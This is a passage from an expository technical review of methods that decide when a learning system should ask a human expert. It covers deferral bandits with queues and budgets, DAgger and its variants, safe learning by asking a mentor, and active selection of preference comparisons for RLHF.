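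Saketos and colleagues observed this trap when they used plain averages to decide which of a language model's answers an expert should review. They simulated an expert who was always right, using the datasets' own answers. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, runs that asked the expert less often tended to have higher regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. In one combination, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs of the same method. Running longer did not help, since ten times as many questions produced about ten times the regret.

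### Acting on a cautious estimate

Their remedy is to replace the average with a lower confidence bound, a low estimate of accuracy that is still compatible with the reviews so far. If the model was right in a share $\hat h$ of $n$ reviews, and the system will handle $T$ cases in total, the bound is the smallest $q\le\hat h$ that satisfies

$$n\left[\hat h\ln\frac{\hat h}{q}+(1-\hat h)\ln\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}\right]\le \ln T+\ln\ln T.$$

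The expression in brackets measures how surprising an average of $\hat h$ would be if the true accuracy were $q$. With $T=10{,}000$, three correct answers out of three give a bound of only 2%, so the program keeps asking. It would need 52 correct answers in a row to raise the bound above 80%, and a program that is right 60% of the time has about a three in a trillion chance of getting them.

Caution leads to unnecessary reviews when the program is good. A program that is right 95% of the time needs about 120 reviews before the bound passes 80%, and one that is right 85% of the time needs about 1,360. Each unnecessary review loses 0.15 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, but the total loss is higher in the second, about 68 compared with 18. For a specialist who can read 100 letters a week, even 120 reviews of one kind of letter is more than a week's work.

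### When reviews have to wait

Experts rarely answer immediately. Saketos and colleagues model this delay as a queue in which each waiting query adds a cost every round, and the program learns the right answer only when the expert reaches the query. They proved that the marginal cost of deferral, the full cost of sending one more query, never falls as the queue grows.

Their main experiments show how steeply the penalty for a query can rise as the queue fills. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. The queue held at most eight queries, and the expert had a 35% chance of finishing one in each round. In the last round, one more query adds a penalty of 0.31 if the queue is empty and 0.91 if seven queries are waiting. The program should therefore defer answers with an estimated accuracy below 69% when the queue is empty, but only those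 below 9% when seven queries are waiting.

For each question, their algorithm takes these steps:

1. Generate 20 answers with the language model, pick the most common one and record how many of the 20 agree with it. This count is the confidence level.
2. Calculate the lower bound on accuracy for each confidence level from the completed reviews.
3. Treat these bounds as the true accuracies, and work backwards from the last round to find the cost of adding one more query to the current queue.
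4. Defer if the expected cost of an error, calculated from the bound, exceeds the cost of deferral. Otherwise, give the model's answer.
5. Update the bounds whenever the expert completes a review.

The low estimates also affect step 3 by making future errors look more common than they are, which can make places in the queue look more valuable. The algorithm can therefore accept some answers it should defer, as well as deferring some it should accept.

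With $K$ confidence levels, regret is at most on the order of $K\ln T/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest nonzero distance between a level's true accuracy and any threshold that the best policy uses. Even if these distances can be arbitrarily small, regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT}$. No algorithm can improve much on these rates in general. Delayed answers add little regret because the number of unanswered queries cannot exceed the queue's capacity.

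The table shows the average regret over 100,000 questions for a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in units of one wrong answer.

| Rule | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | Maths problems (NuminaMath) | Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Lower bound with a smaller safety margin | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Lower bound, ignoring the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |
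| Share of agreeing answers taken as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

Ignoring the queue was usually the worst mistake, though it made no difference when the expert could answer every query before the next question arrived. Treating the share of agreeing answers as the probability that the model was right did better than the cautious rule on NuminaMath but failed on the medical questions, where the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A smaller safety margin gave the lowest regret on all three datasets, so the standard bound was more cautious than it needed to be.

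These tests favour the method in two ways. The simulated expert never made a mistake, and the questions came at random from a fixed dataset, so the model's accuracy at each level never changed. A clinic whose patients change with the seasons would have to give old reviews less weight.

### A total budget as a changing price

The clinic may instead have a fixed number of specialist hours for the whole year. Reid and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem with a knapsack constraint, named after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Each deferral uses some of the budget, and the amount may depend on the case.

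Their algorithm turns the total budget $B$ into a price. After some random choices at the start, it defers case $t$ if

$$\tilde r_{\text{human}}(x_t)-\lambda_t\,\tilde c(x_t)>\tilde r_{\text{model}}(x_t),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the highest plausible reward, $\tilde c$ is the lowest plausible cost of asking and $\lambda_t$ is the current price per unit of cost. The price rises after a case that costs more than the average the budget allows, $B/T$, and falls after a case that costs less. If the clinic can afford one query for every ten letters, a query raises the price about nine times as much as an automatic decision lowers it. The price therefore stays roughly steady when one letter in ten goes to the specialist.

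The regret bound grows with $\sqrt T$, as it would without a budget, but is multiplied by a factor that rises as the budget shrinks. It holds only if $B$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features describing a case. Ignoring constant factors, 52,000 letters and 5,200 reviews a year would satisfy this condition with two features but not with three. The guarantee is therefore of little use to the clinic, though the algorithm may still work well.

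Reid and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on two sets of recorded human answers, measuring the budget in the time people took. One set came from 396 people who each solved ten knapsack puzzles, and the other from 145 people who classified distorted photographs. On the puzzles, with no budget limit, choosing between the person and a simple algorithm earned more than relying on either alone. Smaller budgets led to substantially higher regret, partly because the program had fewer human answers to learn from. On the photographs, the program could not predict who would be slow, which hurt its results most when the budget was tight and the image model was weak.

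### Why one method is optimistic and the other pessimistic

Reid and colleagues use optimistic estimates for the model, while Saketos and colleagues use pessimistic ones, because their systems receive different information when they don't ask the expert.

In the first setting, the program always observes the reward of the option it chose, and in the experiments it also observed the model's result on every case. If it overrates the model, it uses the model, gets poor results and lowers its estimate. In the second setting, using the model's answer doesn't reveal whether that answer was right. An optimistic program would start with an upper bound of 100% on the model's accuracy, accept every answer and never receive any evidence against that bound.

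Both methods favour the option that will provide missing evidence. Under selective feedback, only the expert's answer provides this evidence, so a low estimate of the model's accuracy helps the program learn by making it more likely to ask.

### Asking when the best action is uncertain

Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, also assume that the program sees the reward of its own actions. They aim to prevent harmful experiments. The program finds the action with the highest plausible reward, then calculates the lowest plausible reward for the same action. If the two differ by at least a chosen threshold $\Delta$, it asks the expert.

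This limits how much reward the program can lose when it decides alone. Suppose the chosen action's reward is between 0.7 and 0.9. The program picked the action with the highest upper limit, so no other action can be worth more than 0.9, and the chosen one is at most 0.2 worse than the best. The guarantee holds as long as the true rewards lie within the calculated ranges.

The method has no fixed budget. With $d$ features, the bound on the number of queries grows roughly as $d^2\ln T/\Delta^2$, so halving the threshold $\Delta$ quadruples the bound. The rule can also trigger queries that cannot improve the current decision. If one action is worth between 0.6 and 1.0 and the only alternative is worth at most 0.3, the choice is clear, but the program still queries the expert when $\Delta$ is 0.4 or less.

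Su and colleagues compared three kinds of answer from simulated experts. The expert gave either its action alone, the action with its reward, or estimated rewards for every action. On artificial data, the program stopped querying the expert after about 100 cases when it received only the action, and after fewer than 30 when it received either of the other answers. But the simulated expert often chose badly, and the versions that followed its actions earned less total reward than a standard bandit method that never queried the expert.

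The results were different on data about heart disease, medical images and a robot picking up food. Estimated rewards were less useful there than simple recommendations, because the program's linear model predicted the best action much better than it predicted rewards. In the two medical tests, however, the simulated expert always knew the right answer, so it is not surprising that asking helped.

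### A discount for informative questions

In hospitals, a junior doctor often makes the first decision. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) studies a program that can accept this decision, replace it with its own or ask a senior doctor. The program learns the right answer only when it asks, so it faces the selective-feedback trap.

The obvious rule is to pick the option with the lowest expected penalty for this patient. If the program estimates a 40% chance of error without the senior doctor, and a request counts as 0.6 of an error, it doesn't ask. The method lowers the penalty for a request according to how much the answer should teach the program, measured by information gain. Halving the penalty to 0.3 would make the program ask. The reduction shrinks as the program learns, and a program with nothing left to learn would follow the obvious rule.

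Jarrett and colleagues tested this on six tasks, including diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and grading lung disease in people with cystic fibrosis. They simulated the junior doctor by randomly changing the right answer in half the cases. Over 2,000 Alzheimer's cases, the program wrongly accepted an average of 90 decisions, compared with 305 under the obvious rule. A method that made extra requests at random, tuned to ask about as often overall, wrongly accepted 128. So asking more often could account for most of the improvement over the obvious rule, and choosing informative cases improved the result further. The advantage shrank when they added noise to the right answers in an artificial task.

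### Paying only to learn

Sometimes an expert's answer comes too late to help with the current case. For example, a content filter may have to decide at once whether to block a message, so a moderator can only judge the decision afterwards. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem. The program takes an action, then chooses whether to pay a cost $c$ to see the reward, which otherwise stays hidden.

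Suppose two actions differ in average reward by $\delta$. Leaving out constant factors, it takes $1/\delta^2$ observations to find the better one, at a total cost of $c/\delta^2$. Picking the wrong one for all $T$ cases would lose $T\delta$. The problem is hardest when these two amounts are equal, which happens at $\delta=(c/T)^{1/3}$. Either choice then costs about

$$c^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

With $c=1$ and $T=1{,}000$, the hardest difference is 0.1, and learning and guessing each add about 100 to the regret. Tucker and colleagues proved that every algorithm has at least this order of regret in the worst case.

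This $T^{2/3}$ rate grows faster than the $\sqrt T$ in the guarantees for live queries. With eight times as many cases, $T^{2/3}$ grows fourfold and $\sqrt T$ grows 2.8-fold. The rates differ because an unnecessary live query still supplies a decision, so asking the specialist loses almost nothing when the program is nearly good enough to decide alone. Here, every observation adds the full $c$ to the loss, however close the two actions are.

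Tucker and colleagues propose three rules for when to pay:

- Pay for a fixed number of observations, calculated in advance from $T$ and $c$, and then stop. This works with many existing bandit algorithms, but buys too much information when the problem is easy.
- Pay until one action is clearly better, or until the largest plausible difference is too small to be worth resolving.
- Pay whenever one more observation would lower the upper limit on all future losses by more than $c$.

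The first two rules match the lower bound's dependence on $c$ and $T$, up to logarithmic factors. The third has no such proof for contextual problems, but it can take the case into account. A program that stops asking the expert in a problem without contexts receives no new information and so has no reason to start again, whereas with contexts it can start again when an unfamiliar kind of case arrives.

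They tested the rules on artificial data, and the third also on logs from Yahoo's front page, where the actions were news articles. The third rule eventually did about as well as a linear model that had access to all the data in advance and incurred no penalty for observations. The fixed-number rule did poorly because it requested too many observations. The rewards came from the logs, so the test gives little evidence about how the rules would perform with noisy or inconsistent human ratings.

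### Learning to correct an answer while buying it

A program that uses the specialist's answers unchanged can also stop asking too soon. Suppose a specialist estimates how many weeks each patient can safely wait, and the estimates are three weeks too long on average. Their squared error is 10, of which 9 comes from the bias and 1 from random variation. The program's own squared error is 4, and each query adds a penalty of 1. Using an uncorrected answer gives a total of 11, so the program does better by not asking. Subtracting three weeks from the answer would reduce the total to 2, half the error of the program's own estimate.

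The program has to learn this correction from the answers to queries it has already made. If it has so far learned to subtract only one week, the total cost is 6, and the specialist still looks worse than the program. If it then stops asking, it never learns to subtract the other two weeks.

Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating how good an expert's answers could become after correction. Their method proceeds as follows:

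1. Fit a correction for each expert from that expert's past answers, and a shared correction from everyone's answers. Mix the two according to how well each has worked for that expert.
2. Estimate each expert's error under the best possible correction. Add a bonus in favour of asking if this estimate is uncertain, including an allowance for corrections that are still incomplete.
3. Buy an answer if the expected saving, including the bonus, exceeds the fee. Choose the correction rule before seeing the answer, and apply it afterwards.
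4. Observe the true outcome and update the estimates.

The correction depends on how far the expert's answer is from the program's own prediction, so it can do more than remove a constant bias. The program receives the true outcome in every round, whether or not it consults an expert, and only the answers of experts it didn't consult stay hidden. This much feedback is more realistic for weather forecasts than for urgent referrals. If the errors follow the assumed models, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T\ln T$.

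The tests used one artificial dataset and three temperature or weather series, with simulated sensors or other prediction models serving as the experts. On all four datasets, the method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. On weather data from Jena, for example, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative.

Most of this improvement probably comes from the corrections, and little from better decisions about when to ask. In the main tests on two of the weather series, the program asked for an answer in every scored round. When Montreuil and colleagues gave a standard bandit method the same corrections, it did equally well on three of the four datasets. But as the fee per query on the Jena data rose fiftyfold, the program went from asking in 96% of rounds to 0.1%, and at the highest fee its advantage over the best alternative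 almost disappeared.

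## What changes when one decision affects the next?

When the program sorts one patient's letter badly, the next patient's letter is no harder to sort. In many other tasks, one decision affects the next. Suppose the clinic's program also sets a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug every day for 100 days. Today's dose affects tomorrow's blood pressure, so a bad dose today can make tomorrow's dose harder to choose. In such problems, researchers call the context a *state*, because it partly results from earlier actions.

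### Why copying an expert goes wrong

The simplest approach is to record the specialist's doses and train the program to imitate them. But a good specialist keeps patients' blood pressure in range, so the records contain few patients whose pressure is far too low. One wrong dose can put a patient in a state the records barely cover, where the program is more likely to choose another wrong dose.

Suppose the program has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake on each day in a familiar state, and gets every dose wrong after its first mistake. It will give an average of 4.9 wrong doses in 100 days and 18.8 in 200 days, so doubling the length of treatment nearly quadruples the mistakes. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

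Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, its total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. In some problems this excess does grow with $T^2$. More recordings of the expert help little, because they cover the same states.

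### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to ask the expert about the states that the program itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and fit a policy to the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task. The expert can take over some of the steps in early rounds.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in every state that came up.
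4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and refit the policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

Let $J$ be the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ the expert's policy and $\varepsilon$ the error rate that the best available policy achieves on the states visited during training. After enough rounds, at least one of the learned policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon+\text{a constant}.$$

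Here $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the specialist can undo the effects of a wrong dose within three days, $u$ is about 3 and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If a mistake can spoil the whole treatment, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

DAgger uses many expert queries. If the program treats ten patients for 100 days in each round, the specialist has to answer 1,000 questions per round. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, a person supplied the correct steering for a racing game, at about 1,000 labels per lap. The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, or roughly 15,000 labels, which is about 50 minutes of steering at five labels per second of play. A policy trained only on the person's own laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps were used.

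In a second test, on a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program and each round used 5,000 labels. The policy that only imitated the planner often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger learned to get free of them. It helped less in handwriting recognition, where one decision affects the next only because the program uses its guess at the previous letter to identify the current one, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

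### Asking in only some states

People also find DAgger's questions awkward to answer. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) points out that human operators steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, as happens while the program is driving. Answering constantly also exhausts them.

SafeDAgger, a variant of DAgger, trains a second model to predict, without querying the expert, whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert takes over, and only those states are added to the training data. The tests used a driving simulator in which the expert was a rule-based controller with access to every car's exact position. SafeDAgger and ordinary DAgger trained on the same number of new examples, 70,000 over three rounds, but DAgger's were a random sample of the states it had visited.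 SafeDAgger's policy improved much faster than DAgger's and drove perfectly after the third round, so the gain came from which states were labeled.

A large difference from the expert doesn't always matter, however. A robot arm can take a different path through empty space without harm, while a small deviation can ruin its grip on an object. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore ask for help in two kinds of state:

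- *Novel* states, in which several policies trained on resampled data disagree about what to do.
- *Risky* states, in which a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task is low.

The user chooses how often the robot should ask for help, say in 1% of steps. The program sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited would exceed it. Because there are two thresholds, the robot may ask in up to about 2% of steps, and in the main test the figure was 1.9%. The person hands back control once the robot's proposed actions match their own and the estimated risk is below its median. This stricter condition prevents control from switching back and forth.

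In that test, a person used a keyboard to help a simulated robot pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table gives averages for successful training attempts and the final policy's success rate when working alone.

| Method | Requests for help | Human actions | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings only | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| Person watches and decides when to step in | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
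| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk rule | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty rule | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |

ThriftyDAgger asked for help less often, but each request took longer, and its policy learned from about twice as many human actions as its main rivals' policies did. Part of its lead may come from that extra data. It reduces the person's total burden compared with SafeDAgger only if each switch between tasks takes at least as long as about eight robot actions. On a physical surgical robot, its trained policy routed a cable around pegs without help in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for a policy trained by letting the person decide when to step in.

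Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 insertions and the person found 33 pairs of cards. The figures were 5.1 and 21 for the next-best method that asked for help, and 3.0 and 18 for SafeDAgger, which interrupted people nearly three times as often as ThriftyDAgger. The test is small, but it used live people and measured how the interruptions affected their other work, and few experiments on query budgets do either.

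### Paying to see a reward

Sometimes an expert can't demonstrate the right action but can judge how well things are going. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees a step's reward only if it pays a fixed cost. Tucker and colleagues analysed the single-step version. As with training labels, an agent that values queries one at a time can stop asking too soon.

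When actions lead to new states, the agent must also work out which rewards are worth knowing. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a rating of that position can't help anyone choose a move. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that splits in two at the far end. The agent walks down the corridor whatever its policy is, so only the two end states are worth a query. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives a contrasting example in which the paths divide early, and the agent should query everywhere because every reward affects which path is best from the first state.

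An agent can learn where its actions lead without using any of its query budget, so it may do best to explore first and query once it knows which states it can avoid. But the longer it waits, the fewer attempts each answer can improve. Over 1,000 attempts, an answer in the first can improve the 999 that follow, while an answer in the 900th can improve only 100. The agent may therefore have to query before it knows which states matter.

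One of Krueger and colleagues' methods makes this trade-off with a simple rule. It sets the number of queries for each state and action to

$$N(s,a)=\frac{k\times E\times \mathrm{VoI}(s,a)}{c},$$

where $E$ is the number of attempts left, $c$ is the cost of a query, $\mathrm{VoI}$ is the value per attempt of knowing that reward exactly, and $k$ controls how readily the agent asks. In simulations with 4,096 attempts, this worked well in the split corridor, where it avoided useless queries. In a plain chain of states with a reward only at the end, it asked too much and did worse than a method that gave every state the same number of queries. With expensive queries, an agent that never asked also did remarkably well on the chain. The results are preliminary, and the rule can miss rewards that matter only in combination.

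### When a mistake cannot be undone

DAgger and paid rewards both let the program make mistakes and learn from them. That is unacceptable if a wrong dose can kill the patient. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that irreversible mistakes also make learning impossible in general, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing in advance can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

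Many theoretical results avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the agent regularly restarts. Others measure regret against the best policy from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell incurs no further regret, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

An agent that can ask an expert has another way out. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent sees an input $x_t$ in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never observes it. Regret is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of getting through all $T$ rounds:

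$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The aim is for this total to approach 0 as $T$ grows. A low average would not be enough. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe per round sounds small, but the chance of surviving 10,000 such rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

The agent also needs a reason to trust old advice in new cases. The paper assumes *local generalization*, which means that using the mentor's action for a similar input $x'$ changes the payoff by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs:

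$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

This assumption alone does not make the problem solvable. Suppose $L=1$ and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range made up of 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and advice about one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action adds a catastrophe risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that something similar can happen to any agent that asks questions in a share of rounds that shrinks to 0.

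They escape this result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary problems without catastrophes. Their algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and give less weight to candidate policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy at random according to the weights, and see which action it recommends.
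3. Find the most similar past input for which the mentor chose that action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and do as they do.
4. If it is close enough, take the recommended action.

The first two steps limit how often the agent is wrong, and the third limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the main terms in the bounds are

$$\text{regret: } T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,\qquad \text{queries: } T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\log T.$$

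Both the regret and the share of rounds with a query approach 0, but can do so extremely slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the regret bound takes 8 times as many rounds when each input is one number, and about 2 million times as many when each input is ten numbers. A patient's record contains far more than ten, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't give the clinic a usable guarantee. The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor, and it needs a reliable way to recognise an unfamiliar input.

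An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward when their actions can have permanent effects. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so any reward the agent loses by reaching a bad state counts against it. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of queries falls to 0. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed finitely many states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one. The new bounds allow infinitely many states, although both regret and queries can still grow almost in proportion to $T$ when inputs are complex.

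### Corrections for language-model agents

Agents built on language models also work in many steps. Two studies from 2026 ration the corrections these agents receive in training, using a stronger language model as the expert.

Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, look for the steps at which a correction could change the result. The agent attempts each training task eight times. The program finds states that several attempts have in common and measures how much the action $A$ taken there reveals about the final outcome $O$:

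$$I(A;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid A),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Suppose all eight attempts reach the same state, and four take one action and four another. If every attempt ends in the same way, the score is 0. If the two actions lead to two different endings, it is 1 bit, even when both endings are wrong. The score can therefore point to an important decision in a task that the agent never gets right.

The program sends the highest-scoring decisions to the expert, here Claude Opus, in a single call. The expert writes a short rule and a description of the mistake the rule prevents. In the tests, the agent first tried each new task without the rule. If the agent failed and its attempt matched the description, it tried again with the rule.

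Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of four kinds of task and four agent models. The average gain was 8.3 percentage points after one round and 11.7 at the best-scoring of ten rounds. These figures are inflated, because the agent got a second attempt only when a checker had found the first one wrong, and a clinic often has no such checker.

Which decisions the program picked also mattered less than one would expect from the method. In one comparison over eight combinations, picking decisions by the outcome score gained 12.5 points, and picking them at random gained 8.2. But under the final test procedure, the gains after one round were indistinguishable whether the program picked decisions by this score, by two other scores or at random. Most of the first round's benefit therefore seems to come from having the expert's rule and a second attempt.

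Experts' time is also wasted on problems they can't solve. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use websites, with GPT-4o as its teacher. When the small model failed a task, the system could ask the teacher to attempt it, and it trained the small model on the two attempts only if the teacher succeeded. On one set of 125 tasks, the system made 87 calls when it asked after every failure, and the teacher failed in 41 of them.

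As a remedy, the study's system estimates the teacher's chance of success from similar past failures, giving more weight to the most similar ones. It calls the teacher if the estimate is at least 30% or 35%, depending on the benchmark, or if it has too little evidence. In a replay of a fixed list of 111 failures, this rule needed 84 calls to find 35 failures that the teacher could solve, while random choice needed about 96.

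The full method also trained on only the most informative steps of each attempt. On average it made 22.6% fewer calls and used 52.1% less training computation, but the small model completed fewer tasks in three of the four comparisons.

| Benchmark and training method | Teacher calls | Tasks completed at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 87 → 65 | 37.5 → 40.5 of 125 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 76.5 → 63.5 | 44.5 → 40.5 of 125 |
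| TimeWarp, DPO | 105 → 76.5 | 41 → 39 of 150 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 97.5 → 77 | 50 → 46 of 150 |

DPO and SimPO both train a model to prefer one attempt over another. On MiniWoB with SimPO, the system saved 13 calls but completed four fewer tasks. That is worthwhile only if a completed task is worth less than about three calls. The losses on TimeWarp were no larger than the variation between runs.

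The rule can also fall into the selective-feedback trap, because the system finds out whether the teacher can solve a task only by calling the teacher. With the study's settings, one failed call can stop the system from asking about a nearly identical task again. The teacher's results vary between attempts, so the system may give up on some tasks that the teacher would usually solve.

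## How many human comparisons does active selection save in training language models?

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the context, each possible answer is an action, and the language model is the policy. Training can take hundreds of thousands of choices, so even a small saving on each one would matter.

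### From choices to a trained model

The developer first fits a reward model to the choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

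The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how much the distribution of answers has changed, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing it. DPO trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

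A developer with a limited budget can choose which prompts to ask about, which two answers to show, and whether to collect all the comparisons at the start or in batches as the model improves.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) favour prompts whose answers differ a lot in quality. "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly identical answers, while a question about hacking a computer may produce both refusals and harmful instructions. They sampled five answers per prompt and used an existing reward model to predict how much preferences would vary between pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on the top half of one set of prompts gave a win rate of 36.2% on a standard benchmark, compared with 34.9% for a random half. In another test, the top tenth of the prompts gave 34.3% and the full dataset 32.5%. The paper calls the labels in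 that test human, but a language model produced them. The test also lacked a comparison with a random tenth, which might have done nearly as well as the top tenth.

### When an uncertain choice teaches nothing

When two answers are equally good, a person is equally likely to choose either one, no matter how well the developer knows the reward function. Uncertainty sampling would rank this pair first, but the developer would learn nothing from the comparison, as with the clinic's dizziness letters.

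With an ensemble of reward models, information gain can separate this noise from uncertainty about the reward. The gain is 0 if every model gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, but 0.28 bits if half the models give it an 80% chance and the other half give it 20%.

Training many large reward models would take a lot of computation, so researchers look for ways to measure this uncertainty with less. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tracks the uncertainty for a few combinations of the model's parameters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) calculates it only for the reward model's last layer.

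Cercola and colleagues tested their method on a language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of a human. A reward model trained on 1,400 comparisons selected by the method predicted 59.7% of choices correctly, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were random. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. The method's figures are for the best of five settings, picked after seeing the results. In the larger test, the best setting compared strong answers with each other, while choosing the most uncertain alternative for comparison gave 58.7%.

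### The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways, using up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison each.

| Method | When the language model changes | Which two answers the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the choices are in | Two random answers from the original model |
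| Periodic | Retrained after every 25,600 choices | Two random answers from the latest version |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two picked at random from 16 new answers |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The two of 16 new answers on which the ensemble disagrees most |

The ensemble consists of 100 small networks that share the main reward model's body, so it adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, every network predicts the chance that one answer beats the other. The program sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. When one prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment," and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

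The information-directed method matched the offline method's win rate with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, while the offline method used 200,000. The win rate was measured against the original model on 1,000 new prompts.

That tenfold saving combines two changes. One is updating the model during collection, so that raters compare answers from the current model instead of the original one. Even without careful selection of pairs, this online method did much better than the offline method. The basic training rule makes an answer more likely if its predicted chance of beating the other answer is above 50%, and less likely if it is below. Under this rule, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every update.

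The other change is choosing which pair to compare. The online and information-directed methods follow the same schedule, so the information-directed method's further improvement is mostly due to pair choice. Their reward models also differ slightly in the final layers, but giving the other methods the more complex version didn't help them. Pair choice therefore accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

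The experiment simulated all the human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. The simulator scored each answer, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability for each choice, and drew a choice at random according to those probabilities. The same simulator determined the final win rates, so the experiment measured how quickly Gemma learned to give answers that the simulator would choose. The simulator's choices also followed exactly the formula that the learning algorithm assumed.

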